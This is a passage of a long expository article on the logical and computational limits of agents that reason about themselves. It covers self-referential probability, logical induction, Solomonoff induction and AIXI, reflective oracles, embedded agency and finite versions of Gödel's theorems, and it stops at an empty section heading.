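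Mercier and colleagues think this is still not good enough. The program can never determine how close its current guess is to the right probability, or even whether the guess is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on methods that are only right in the long run, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. The program has no such guarantee, and Mercier and colleagues argue that for finite beings a near miss is no better than a large one.

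The paper's last theorem is that no program can compute a coherent P to arbitrary precision. If one could, a program could also build a theory by going through the sentences in order as before. Instead of tossing a coin to choose between A and ¬A, it would compute their probabilities, given the earlier choices, until one was clearly above 0, and add that sentence. At least one must be above 0, since the two add up to 1. Every finite set of choices would have positive probability, so the choices would never contradict each other or PA. The program would therefore produce a complete and consistent theory that contains PA, which is impossible by the first incompleteness theorem.

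A program that could only approach each probability from below would not help. Subtracting a lower bound on P(¬A) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(A), so the program would give both probabilities to any precision.

### A sentence about its own probability

Adding a symbol for P to the representation language lets the agent state claims about its own probabilities. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1". Suppose the agent knows its probabilities exactly, so that it is certain of every true claim that one of them equals 1 or is below 1.

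- If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain that its probability for G is 1. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.
- If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain that it is below 1. That is what G states, so P(G) = 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so no agent with coherent probabilities has exact knowledge of them. G is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a weaker principle that avoids the contradiction. For all fractions a and b, and every sentence A of the extended language, it requires that

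if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < my probability for A < b") = 1.

The agent can then know each of its probabilities to any desired precision, but it need not be certain of the exact value. This removes the first contradiction above. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is between 0.999 and 1.001, or in any narrower range around 1, but not that it is exactly 1. The second contradiction remains, so P(G) must be 1. The agent is then certain of G, which states that P(G) is below 1. This belief is false, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

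The sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3" gets a probability of exactly 0.3. If the probability were higher, the agent would be certain that it was higher, and so certain that the sentence was false. If it were lower, the agent would be certain that the sentence was true. At 0.3, the agent is certain that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below 0.3.

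MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) compares assigning probabilities to sentences with leaving some sentences without a truth value, as Kripke's construction does. The second approach leaves many harmless sentences about the language itself without a truth value, along with the liar sentence, whereas the probabilistic approach gives every sentence a probability. Although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a nearly exact description of the agent's probabilities.

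#### Why such probabilities exist

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, a type of result that guarantees that some object is unchanged by a given operation.

1. Consider all coherent ways of assigning probabilities to the sentences of the extended language. The average of two coherent assignments is also coherent, and any endless sequence of them contains a subsequence that converges to a coherent one.
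2. For each assignment P, let R(P) be the set of assignments that are right about P. An assignment belongs to R(P) if it gives probability 1 to "the probability of A is between a and b" whenever P(A) is in fact between a and b. R(P) is never empty, because the axioms of PA say nothing about the new symbol, and we can take it to stand for P.
3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some P belongs to its own R(P), as long as R has no sudden jumps. This P is right about itself, as the principle requires.

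The weakening prevents the jumps. Suppose a sequence of assignments converges to P. If P(A) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on, every assignment in the sequence also gives A a probability strictly between a and b. But if P(A) is exactly 1, the others may all give A a probability slightly below 1, so what a requirement to be right about exact values demands could change suddenly at P.

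The theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to find it. P is coherent, and the last result of Mercier and colleagues shows that no program can compute a coherent P.

An agent that obeys the principle also cannot be certain that it does, even though its beliefs about its own probabilities are almost exactly right. If it were certain that it obeys the principle and is coherent, it could follow the argument that P(G) must be 1, and would be certain that its probability for G is 1. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, although the principle requires it to be 1.

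### Axioms for an agent's own probabilities

One can also ask which principles an agent can use to reason about its own probabilities, instead of looking for suitable probabilities. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb start from the basic laws of probability and a rule that gives probability 1 to whatever the axioms prove. Under this rule, an agent that adopts a principle as an axiom is also certain of it. Several plausible principles then lead to contradictions.

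One is positive introspection, meaning that if the agent is certain of A, it is certain that it is certain of A. Suppose it is certain of G. By introspection, it is also certain that its probability for G is 1, and so that G is false. It cannot be certain of both G and its negation, so its probability for G must be below 1. This argument proves G, so by the rule the agent is certain of G, which is a contradiction.

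Another comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought it uncontroversial. It requires that an agent's probability for A, given that its probability for A is 0.7, be 0.7, and similarly for every other value. For G and the value 1, it requires that the agent be certain of G given that its probability for G is 1. But G is false under that condition, so the principle can hold only if the condition has probability 0. The agent is then certain that its probability for G is below 1, and so certain of G. Since this argument is a proof, the rule makes the agent certain that its probability for G is 1, which contradicts its certainty that the probability is below 1.

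The agent cannot even adopt the principle that everything its axioms prove has probability 1. It can prove that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so with this principle it could prove that its axioms do not prove 0 = 1. By the second incompleteness theorem, its axioms would then be inconsistent. The agent can still assign probability 1 to each statement once it has found a proof, but it cannot turn this rule into a general statement about all its proofs. Reflection principles for proofs raise the same difficulty.

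The Gaifman condition is a problem here too, because adding it as an axiom makes the system ω-inconsistent, like the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth. Without the condition, all the theorems are true on a suitable reading, and the system proves nothing new about mathematics. Cieśliński and colleagues therefore recommend this version as a basis for further work.

*How to express self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) applies Kripke's method to probability. Some self-referential sentences then have only a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. This avoids contradictions, but the agent has no definite opinion about those sentences.

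### Logical induction

Mercier and colleagues end by suggesting that a computable method would have to stop requiring the agent to know every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues had already developed such a method. They wanted an agent that can be unsure about a digit of π before calculating it, and that improves its probabilities the longer it thinks.

#### A market in sentences

The agent's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Each day the agent publishes a finite list of prices, and a theorem prover adds some sentences to its list of proved sentences. Traders then buy and sell shares at the agent's prices.

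A trader's shares may remain unsettled for a long time. Until then, they are valued under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the highest of these values grows without limit over time while the lowest never falls below some fixed loss. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to decide on its orders for day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³.

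This requirement makes every price converge. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent.

The prices can also become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose an efficient program produces an endless list of theorems. If the agent kept pricing them too low, a trader could profit by buying each one and waiting for its proof. The agent's price for the n-th theorem on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof takes far longer than n days to appear.

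Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this to the halting problem. If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the agent learns to expect them to halt. If it lists programs that never halt, the agent learns not to expect the nth program to halt within any number of steps that can be computed from n. But the agent may never rule out that these programs halt eventually, because the probability it gives a sentence converges to 0 only if the theory refutes that sentence. If a program p runs forever and the theory cannot prove this, "p halts" keeps a positive probability in the limit.

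#### How to set the prices

A program can find prices that no efficient trader exploits. Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* divides it into three parts.

1. The Budgeter gives each trader a budget and scales down any trades that could lose more than that.
2. The TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders, with various budgets, into one supertrader. Later traders on the list get smaller and smaller shares of the money, so the supertrader's total possible loss is finite. If any one trader could exploit the market, the supertrader could too.
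3. The MarketMaker looks at how the supertrader would respond to any given prices, and chooses prices at which it can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Suitable prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. One adjustment raises the price of every share the supertrader would buy and lowers the price of every share it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the supertrader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit. The MarketMaker searches for a close enough approximation to these prices. If the gains each day's approximation allows shrink fast enough, their total stays finite.

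#### What the agent knows about itself

The agent's prices are the output of a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them, and traders can bet on these sentences. As a result, the agent learns its own prices. For any efficiently generated list of sentences with a range for each, if a sentence's price today is inside its range by a small margin, then in the long run the agent is almost certain that it is inside. If the price is outside by that margin, the agent is almost certain that it is outside. The margin can shrink over time but can never be zero.

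The reason is again a liar sentence, "my price for this sentence today is below 0.5", with a new one each day. If the price were always 0.3, each sentence would be true, and a trader could buy them all and make 70 cents a share. If it were always 0.7, each would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. So the price approaches 0.5. A trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so it cannot switch from buying to selling exactly at 0.5. If it could buy at every price below 0.5 and sell at every other price, it would still make about 50 cents a share.

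A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. In the long run, the probability it gives a sentence A today is close to the probability it expects to give A on a given later day. This would still allow an agent to expect its future self to work out the right answer and then believe the opposite, as long as the errors cancelled out. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger theorem. Roughly, the agent's present probability for A, given that its later probability for A will be above 0.9, is at least about 0.9.

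The exact version of this would fail for a sentence stating that its own later probability will be below 0.9. If the later probability will be above 0.9, the sentence is false. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. A later probability of 0.9 or less does not count as above 0.9, one that exceeds 0.9 by at least a small margin counts fully, and one in between counts partially.

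Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from having general trust in a successor that uses the same theory. A logical inductor can trust a later version of itself that uses the same method, but only by expecting the later version's probabilities to be about right. It also learns to expect that PA will produce no contradiction within any number of steps a program can specify. But if its theorem prover uses PA, its probability for Con(PA) stays below 1 even in the limit, because only theorems of PA reach 1.

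#### What the guarantees leave out

Almost all of these results are about the long run. The agent would still be a logical inductor if its prices on the first million days were nonsense. No program can work out how far today's prices are from their limits, because it could then compute the limiting prices to any precision, and no program can do this for coherent prices. Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities therefore also applies to the limit of logical induction. However, the prices along the way meet a useful standard, since no efficient trader can keep making money from them.

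The method is also extremely slow. Trying every combination of whole-cent prices for just 20 sentences would mean checking up to 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, combinations. Better programming could reduce this number, but no logical inductor can be efficient by the standard it applies to its traders. If it were, a trader could run the agent's own program to find today's price for the liar sentence, then place a fixed order to buy or sell. The order would satisfy the continuity rule because it does not depend on the price. By waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, the trader would gain at least 50 cents a share every time, with a limited possible loss.

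Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It does not choose which questions to work on, and it is unclear whether it assigns sensible probabilities to what would happen if a false mathematical claim were true. An agent may need such probabilities to compare its options, since it may be able to prove that it will not take some of them.

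Logical induction is still a standard reference point. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents it as a way for an agent to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before finding a proof either way. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) obtains related long-run guarantees for an idealised predictor that can consult a reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can also consult it, sometimes answering at random to avoid contradictions. The predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of its data, even if no program could generate the rest. For example, it can learn that every second bit repeats the one before.

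## Can an agent's model of the world contain the agent itself?

A learner can come to believe only hypotheses it can represent, so its set of hypotheses works like a representation language. Demski's finite-state learner, for example, could not learn to match nested brackets because none of its hypotheses described them. A larger set of hypotheses avoids that failure, but any learner that is itself a program still fails in some worlds that a program can generate, including worlds that contain a copy of the learner and react to its predictions.

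### Putnam's diagonal argument

A simple learning problem is to predict the next bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits so far. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a general method of prediction to eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate and to be computable itself, but no method meets both conditions.

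For any computable predictor, we can write a program that generates a sequence the predictor predicts badly. At each step, the program runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. One such predictor, Laplace's rule, sets the probability of a 1 to the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two.

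| Bits so far | Laplace's probability for 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence is 010101…, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. A predictor that looks for alternating bits would learn this sequence, but the same method would generate a different sequence that this predictor could not learn.

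The program that generates the sequence contains a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what the copy predicts, so the predictor fails even though this world is small. The diagonal lemma uses the same trick, but Putnam's argument requires no axioms and no language of arithmetic.

### How complex a good predictor must be

Putnam's argument leaves open whether a short program could learn all reasonably simple sequences. Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on.

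A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its start. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n bits long. Adding a few instructions to the predictor produces a program that generates a sequence it cannot learn. That sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor can't be much shorter than n bits.

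A predictor of about that length does exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. A predictor with h built in can run all programs of up to n bits until h of them have produced enough output to include the next bit, then predict that bit from the first one whose output matches the bits so far. Eventually, only the h programs that never stop producing output get that far. But no general method can find h.

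Legg also proved that for large n, no formal system can prove that a particular program is such a predictor. Otherwise, a program could search the system's proofs for a predictor for complexity n and then run the one it found. This search program would itself be a predictor for complexity n but much shorter than n bits, since n takes only about log₂ n bits to write. Legg estimated that the limit would begin when n is around 1,000. The theorem is stated for consistent systems, but the proof also assumes that what the system proves about predictors is true.

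Legg concluded that designing very powerful predictors must become mainly experimental. However, the sequences that require long predictors also take extremely long to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. This predictor is even slower than those programs, much as a logical inductor must be slower than the traders it competes with.

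### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. Its hypotheses are all the programs that might be generating the bits. It assigns each string the probability that a universal computer's output starts with that string when the computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of coming up. To predict the next bit, it divides the probability of each possible continuation by the probability of the string so far. If a prediction that gave the actual bit probability p has a loss of −log₂ p, then on any sequence, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, roughly the length of that predictor's program.

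A program can approach the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to a string from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its approximations can go down as well as up, and it is only limit computable. Putnam's argument shows that no program can compute these predictions, because they become accurate on every computable sequence. The hypotheses therefore leave out some worlds in which a machine acts on the predictions, such as one where it always outputs the bit with the lower predicted probability.

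A machine that could look up answers to the halting problem could compute the predictions. But the hypotheses would still leave out worlds that use the same answers, and predicting all of those worlds would require a stronger source of answers. Kusum notes that every source of definite answers leaves this gap.

Approximations do not avoid the problem either. Anyone who uses them has to decide when to stop improving each one, and if a program makes that decision, Sterkenburg points out, the result is a computable predictor, which loses the guarantee. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as Solomonoff induction. This weakens a common reply to the objection that Solomonoff induction's predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, which is that the choice stops mattering in the long run.

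AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time, then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that produce observations and rewards in response to its actions, and shorter programs again have more weight. AIXI is incomputable because it relies on the same kind of predictions as Solomonoff induction, but its hypotheses describe only computable environments, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and never has to think about themselves.

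### Could a richer language cover everything?

One could also allow hypotheses that no program can generate. In the mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that they say solve the halting problem. Scientists test a sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Solomonoff induction assigns probability zero to the claim that the box is always right, however many tests it passes, because no program could generate all the right answers. A person would think the claim unlikely but not impossible.

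Suppose the hypotheses include everything definable in a richer language. The aliens could then offer a box that determines which sentences of that language are true. By Tarski's theorem, the language cannot define what this box does, so the claim that the box works again gets probability zero. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes this argument for second-order logic, which is much more expressive than the language of arithmetic.

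Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gave a second argument. Any assignment of probabilities to the whole numbers gives some numbers a probability below one in a googolplex. The smallest of these has a short description, "the smallest number to which this assignment gives a probability below one in a googolplex". But a universal assignment should not give such a low probability to anything with a short description. The argument works only if the language can define the probabilities, so it shows that an assignment that is universal for a language cannot be defined in that language. It does not refute Solomonoff induction, which favours numbers with short programs, because a number can have a short definition without having a short program.

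In *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, Ben Goertzel answered Dai's first argument by saying that such paradoxes never occur in a finite system's experience. He is largely right as far as predicting the box's answers goes. Suppose the scientists ask whether each of the first million programs on a fixed list halts. A short program that is given the number of programs and the number that halt can reproduce all the answers by running the programs until that many have halted. Each number takes about 20 bits, so Solomonoff induction's total log loss over the million answers is only around 40 bits plus a constant. But Solomonoff induction can never conclude that the box will always be right.

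### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Many guarantees about learning assume realizability, which *Embedded Agency* defines as the agent's prior (its starting probabilities) giving the true environment at least some probability. Without this assumption, an agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way still predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis. But its probabilities may oscillate forever or fail to match actual frequencies, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be badly wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts also assume realizability.

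For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 70% of the time or one that lands heads 30% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Once there have been ten more heads than tails, the agent favours the 70% hypothesis by nearly 5,000 to 1. But a fair coin will eventually produce ten more tails than heads, and the agent will then favour the 30% hypothesis just as strongly. It will keep switching between the two forever.

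Realizability is especially hard to achieve for an agent inside the world it is learning about. The agent can store a complete description of its own program, and it might even know the exact laws of its universe but be able to work out only some of their consequences. A world that reacts to the agent's model is more difficult. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of mapping the final route of a road under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

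Solomonoff induction can go wrong even when the sequence reacts less strongly to its predictions. Kusum describes a sequence, due to Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the odd bits depend on the predictor's own predictions. The predictor never becomes reliably confident of the rule for even bits, although the rule always holds.

In games, adding the missing hypotheses may not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers two players who each have a set of hypotheses about the other's strategy and choose the best response to their beliefs. If player 1's strategy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, we can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs, and so perhaps its strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's hypotheses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of hypotheses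 that already includes the strategies players choose when their beliefs are based on that set.

### Oracles that may answer at random

Players cannot solve this problem by simulating each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's program to see what it will choose, neither ever finishes.

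Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed an imaginary device that programs can consult instead. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
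- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Now let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5. M outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.5, M outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5. The oracle must then always answer yes, so q is 1, which is a contradiction.
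- If q is above 0.5, M outputs 1 with a probability below 0.5. The oracle must then always answer no, so q is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is 0.5, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle therefore has to answer yes exactly half the time. If M asked about 0.3 instead, it would have to answer yes 70% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once. Their proof uses a generalization of the fixed-point theorem behind the self-referential probabilities of Christiano and others.

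An agent with two possible actions can ask the oracle a single question to find out which has the higher expected utility. When such agents play a game, the other players are part of the program that describes each agent's world. The agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

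*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, but none is computable. Another diagonal argument shows why none is computable. If a program could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes to any question, a second program could estimate this probability for the question of whether it outputs 1 itself. The second program could then output 0 if the oracle would probably answer yes, and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

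A version of Solomonoff induction with access to a reflective oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. Kusum's predictor is one example, and it predicts almost as well as any other program that can consult the oracle.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to design agents that consider themselves part of the world. AIXI predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, but their agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations.

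Meulemans and colleagues also introduce an alternative oracle, which answers questions only about the agent's own predictions. The agent makes these predictions by averaging over all the universes, which can also consult the oracle, so the predictions and the oracle's answers depend on each other. They prove that a consistent combination of predictions and answers exists if each universe sets a limit, before producing each bit, on how many times it will consult the oracle for that bit.

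The set of universes then includes some with agents that predict the same way. If the true universe is in the set, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if that universe contains other agents that are still learning. When several such agents interact, each one's strategy comes close to the best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of the others.

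These beliefs can lead to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself can treat its choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and so cooperate. Under classical game theory, the agent should still defect, because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that cooperating is rational in this case.

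No program could run these agents exactly. Meulemans and colleagues do not require their new oracle to be computable. An agent can use it to calculate its predictions to any precision, and it learns to predict every computable sequence. Putnam's argument implies that no computable predictor can do this, so the oracle cannot be computable. The limit on questions means that agents with this oracle can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow planning over an endless future, but *Embedded Agency* points out that agents using them need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs.

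## What changes when time and memory are finite?

No program answers every halting question correctly, so even an agent with unlimited time and memory cannot settle them all. An agent with finite time and memory also cannot settle some questions that a program can, because settling them takes more steps than any such agent could carry out. This second limit applies even to languages too weak for Gödel's theorems.

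Adding a time limit to a halting question makes it answerable, but finding the answer can still take too long. We can find out whether a program p halts on input i within t steps by running p on i for t steps. Even a short question can have a huge t, since a trillion trillion takes only 25 digits to write. But no method is always much faster than running the program. Suppose a program H could answer every such question in fewer than t/2 steps. We can then reuse the proof that no program decides halting. For a large t, we can write a program K that uses H to find out whether a given program halts on its own text within t steps. K loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When K is run on its own text, a yes from H is wrong because K never stops, and a no is wrong because K stops after little more than t/2 steps, which is within the limit.

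### Decidable but too slow

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition alone, is decidable because a program can remove the quantifiers from any sentence one at a time. For example, it can replace ∃y (x = y + y) with "x is divisible by 2". This eventually leaves only statements about particular numbers, which the program can check directly. However, each replacement can make the formula much longer.

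In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that no decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic can avoid such long running times. For some constant c above 0, every procedure takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n, for all large enough n. If c were 1/10, a sentence of 100 symbols could require 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The same bound applies to proof length in any complete set of axioms that a program can quickly recognise.

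Presburger arithmetic has no fast decision procedure because its short sentences can define multiplication for all numbers up to an enormous limit, although no sentence defines it for all numbers. Short sentences can therefore describe very long computations, and a fast decision procedure would predict their results much faster than running the computations.

### Consistency without numbers

The second limit probably affects even propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not" and has no quantifiers. An agent can check whether its beliefs about such statements are consistent by trying every combination of true and false, but 300 statements have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used similar figures in the 1980s to argue that people must reason by shortcuts.

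Nobody knows whether there is always a much faster way to test propositional consistency than trying every combination of truth values. P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Propositional consistency is in NP, because a program can easily check whether a given combination of truth values makes all the beliefs true. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that if propositional consistency is in P, then so is every other question in NP.

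Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. The question was still open at the end of November 2026, although AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, up from 95% before that result.

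Aaronson had earlier lowered it from 97% because AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was roughly that the time needed to check propositional consistency grows at least as fast as some exponential, such as 1.01ⁿ. The refutation makes no difference to any real agent. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, including every input that fits in a computer's memory. A proof that P = NP might be equally useless in practice, as Basu and Sabin point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026).

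Gödel had asked a closely related question in a letter to von Neumann in March 1956. He imagined a machine that determines whether a formula has a proof of length n, and asked how quickly the number of steps the best such machine needs must grow with n. If the number grew only like n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Such a machine would remove much of the second limit, but it would not refute the incompleteness theorems, since it would still find no proof of a sentence that has none.

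### Proving consistency up to a limit

Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it can prove Con_T(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many possible proofs to check. The second incompleteness theorem does not rule out these proofs, but a finite counterpart of the theorem gives a lower bound on their length.

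As Pudlák recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that every proof of Con_T(n) in T has a length of at least n^ε, for some ε above 0 that depends on T. The argument adapts Gödel's:

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "D has no proof of at most n symbols".
2. If D had such a short proof, T could verify it and so refute D, which would make T inconsistent. So D is true, and every proof of it has more than n symbols.
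3. A short argument in T derives D from the statement that T has no contradiction up to some larger limit m, where m is a fixed power of n. Proofs of Con_T(m) therefore cannot be much shorter than n, which is a fixed root of m.

In 1986 Pudlák found proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is only polynomial in n. His method works for many standard theories, including PA and set theory. Like Artemov's argument about PA, it uses truth definitions for formulas of limited complexity, which avoids checking all the possible proofs one by one. For theories with finitely many axioms and a convenient way of writing proofs, the length of the shortest proof is at most proportional to n and at least proportional to n/(log n)².

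*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives the second incompleteness theorem from Friedman's bound. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove Con_T(n) by substituting n into the general statement. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, this would add a few hundred symbols, because n has 333 binary digits. But if ε were 1/2, the bound would require at least 10⁵⁰ symbols. Whatever ε is, the proof by substitution would be shorter than the bound allows for large enough n.

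An agent can therefore vouch for its own reasoning up to any fixed proof length, if it has enough time and memory to complete the proof. It can also prove "if A has a proof of at most n symbols, then A" for any particular A and n. If A has such a proof, the agent can use it to prove A. Otherwise, the agent can check that no such proof exists. Limiting the length of a successor's proofs thus weakens the Löbian obstacle, though the time and memory required grow with the limit.

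#### Vouching for a stronger theory

Pudlák conjectures that a theory S needs far longer proofs for finite consistency statements about a stronger theory. Suppose T proves that S is consistent, as S + Con(S) does, and let Con_T(n) be the statement that no contradiction can be proved in T in n symbols or fewer. According to the conjecture, the shortest proofs of Con_T(n) in S grow faster than any fixed power of n. Pudlák argues that this is the right finite version of Gödel's theorem, because what matters is that no theory can prove the consistency of all the others, rather than that a theory cannot prove its own.

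T has to be substantially stronger than S for this to happen. Pavel Hrubeš found true sentences that S cannot prove but that we can add to S while keeping the consistency proofs polynomial. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) studies such a case, where the added sentence is a weakened statement of consistency.

A weaker conjecture is that every sound theory has at least one true extension whose finite consistency it cannot prove in polynomial length. Monroe (2026) notes in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* that this too is open. A proof of this finite version of Gödel's theorem would show that no proof system has short refutations of all inconsistent sets of propositional claims, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

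### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

A stronger theory can easily prove that a weaker one is consistent. Let PA⁺ be PA together with Con(PA). PA⁺ can prove that no PA proof of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols ends in a contradiction by substituting that number into its new axiom. PA can prove the same statement, but by Friedman's bound its proof may have to be enormously longer.

Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. He compared arithmetic with a theory that also has sets of numbers, then with one that has sets of such sets, and so on. At each step, the stronger theory shortens the proofs of infinitely many sentences that the weaker one already proves, by more than any computable function chosen in advance. A later argument by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski shows why the same is true of PA and PA⁺, assuming that PA is consistent:

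1. For any sentence B, PA⁺ has a short proof of "Con(PA) or B", because Con(PA) is one of its axioms.
2. PA proves "Con(PA) or B" exactly when PA + ¬Con(PA) proves B.
3. Suppose a computable function f limited the difference, so that whenever PA⁺ proves a sentence in k symbols, PA either proves it in at most f(k) symbols or not at all. A program could then find out whether PA proves "Con(PA) or B" by checking all proofs up to that length.
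4. The program would thereby decide what PA + ¬Con(PA) proves. But this theory is consistent and contains Q, so no program can decide what it proves.

An agent with finite time cannot prove a sentence whose shortest proof is too long for it to find, just as it cannot prove a sentence that has no proof. Adding an axiom can shorten proofs, so it can help the agent even with questions that its old axioms already settle. The agent still needs a good reason to believe the axiom, because false axioms can also shorten proofs.

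### Programs that read each other's code

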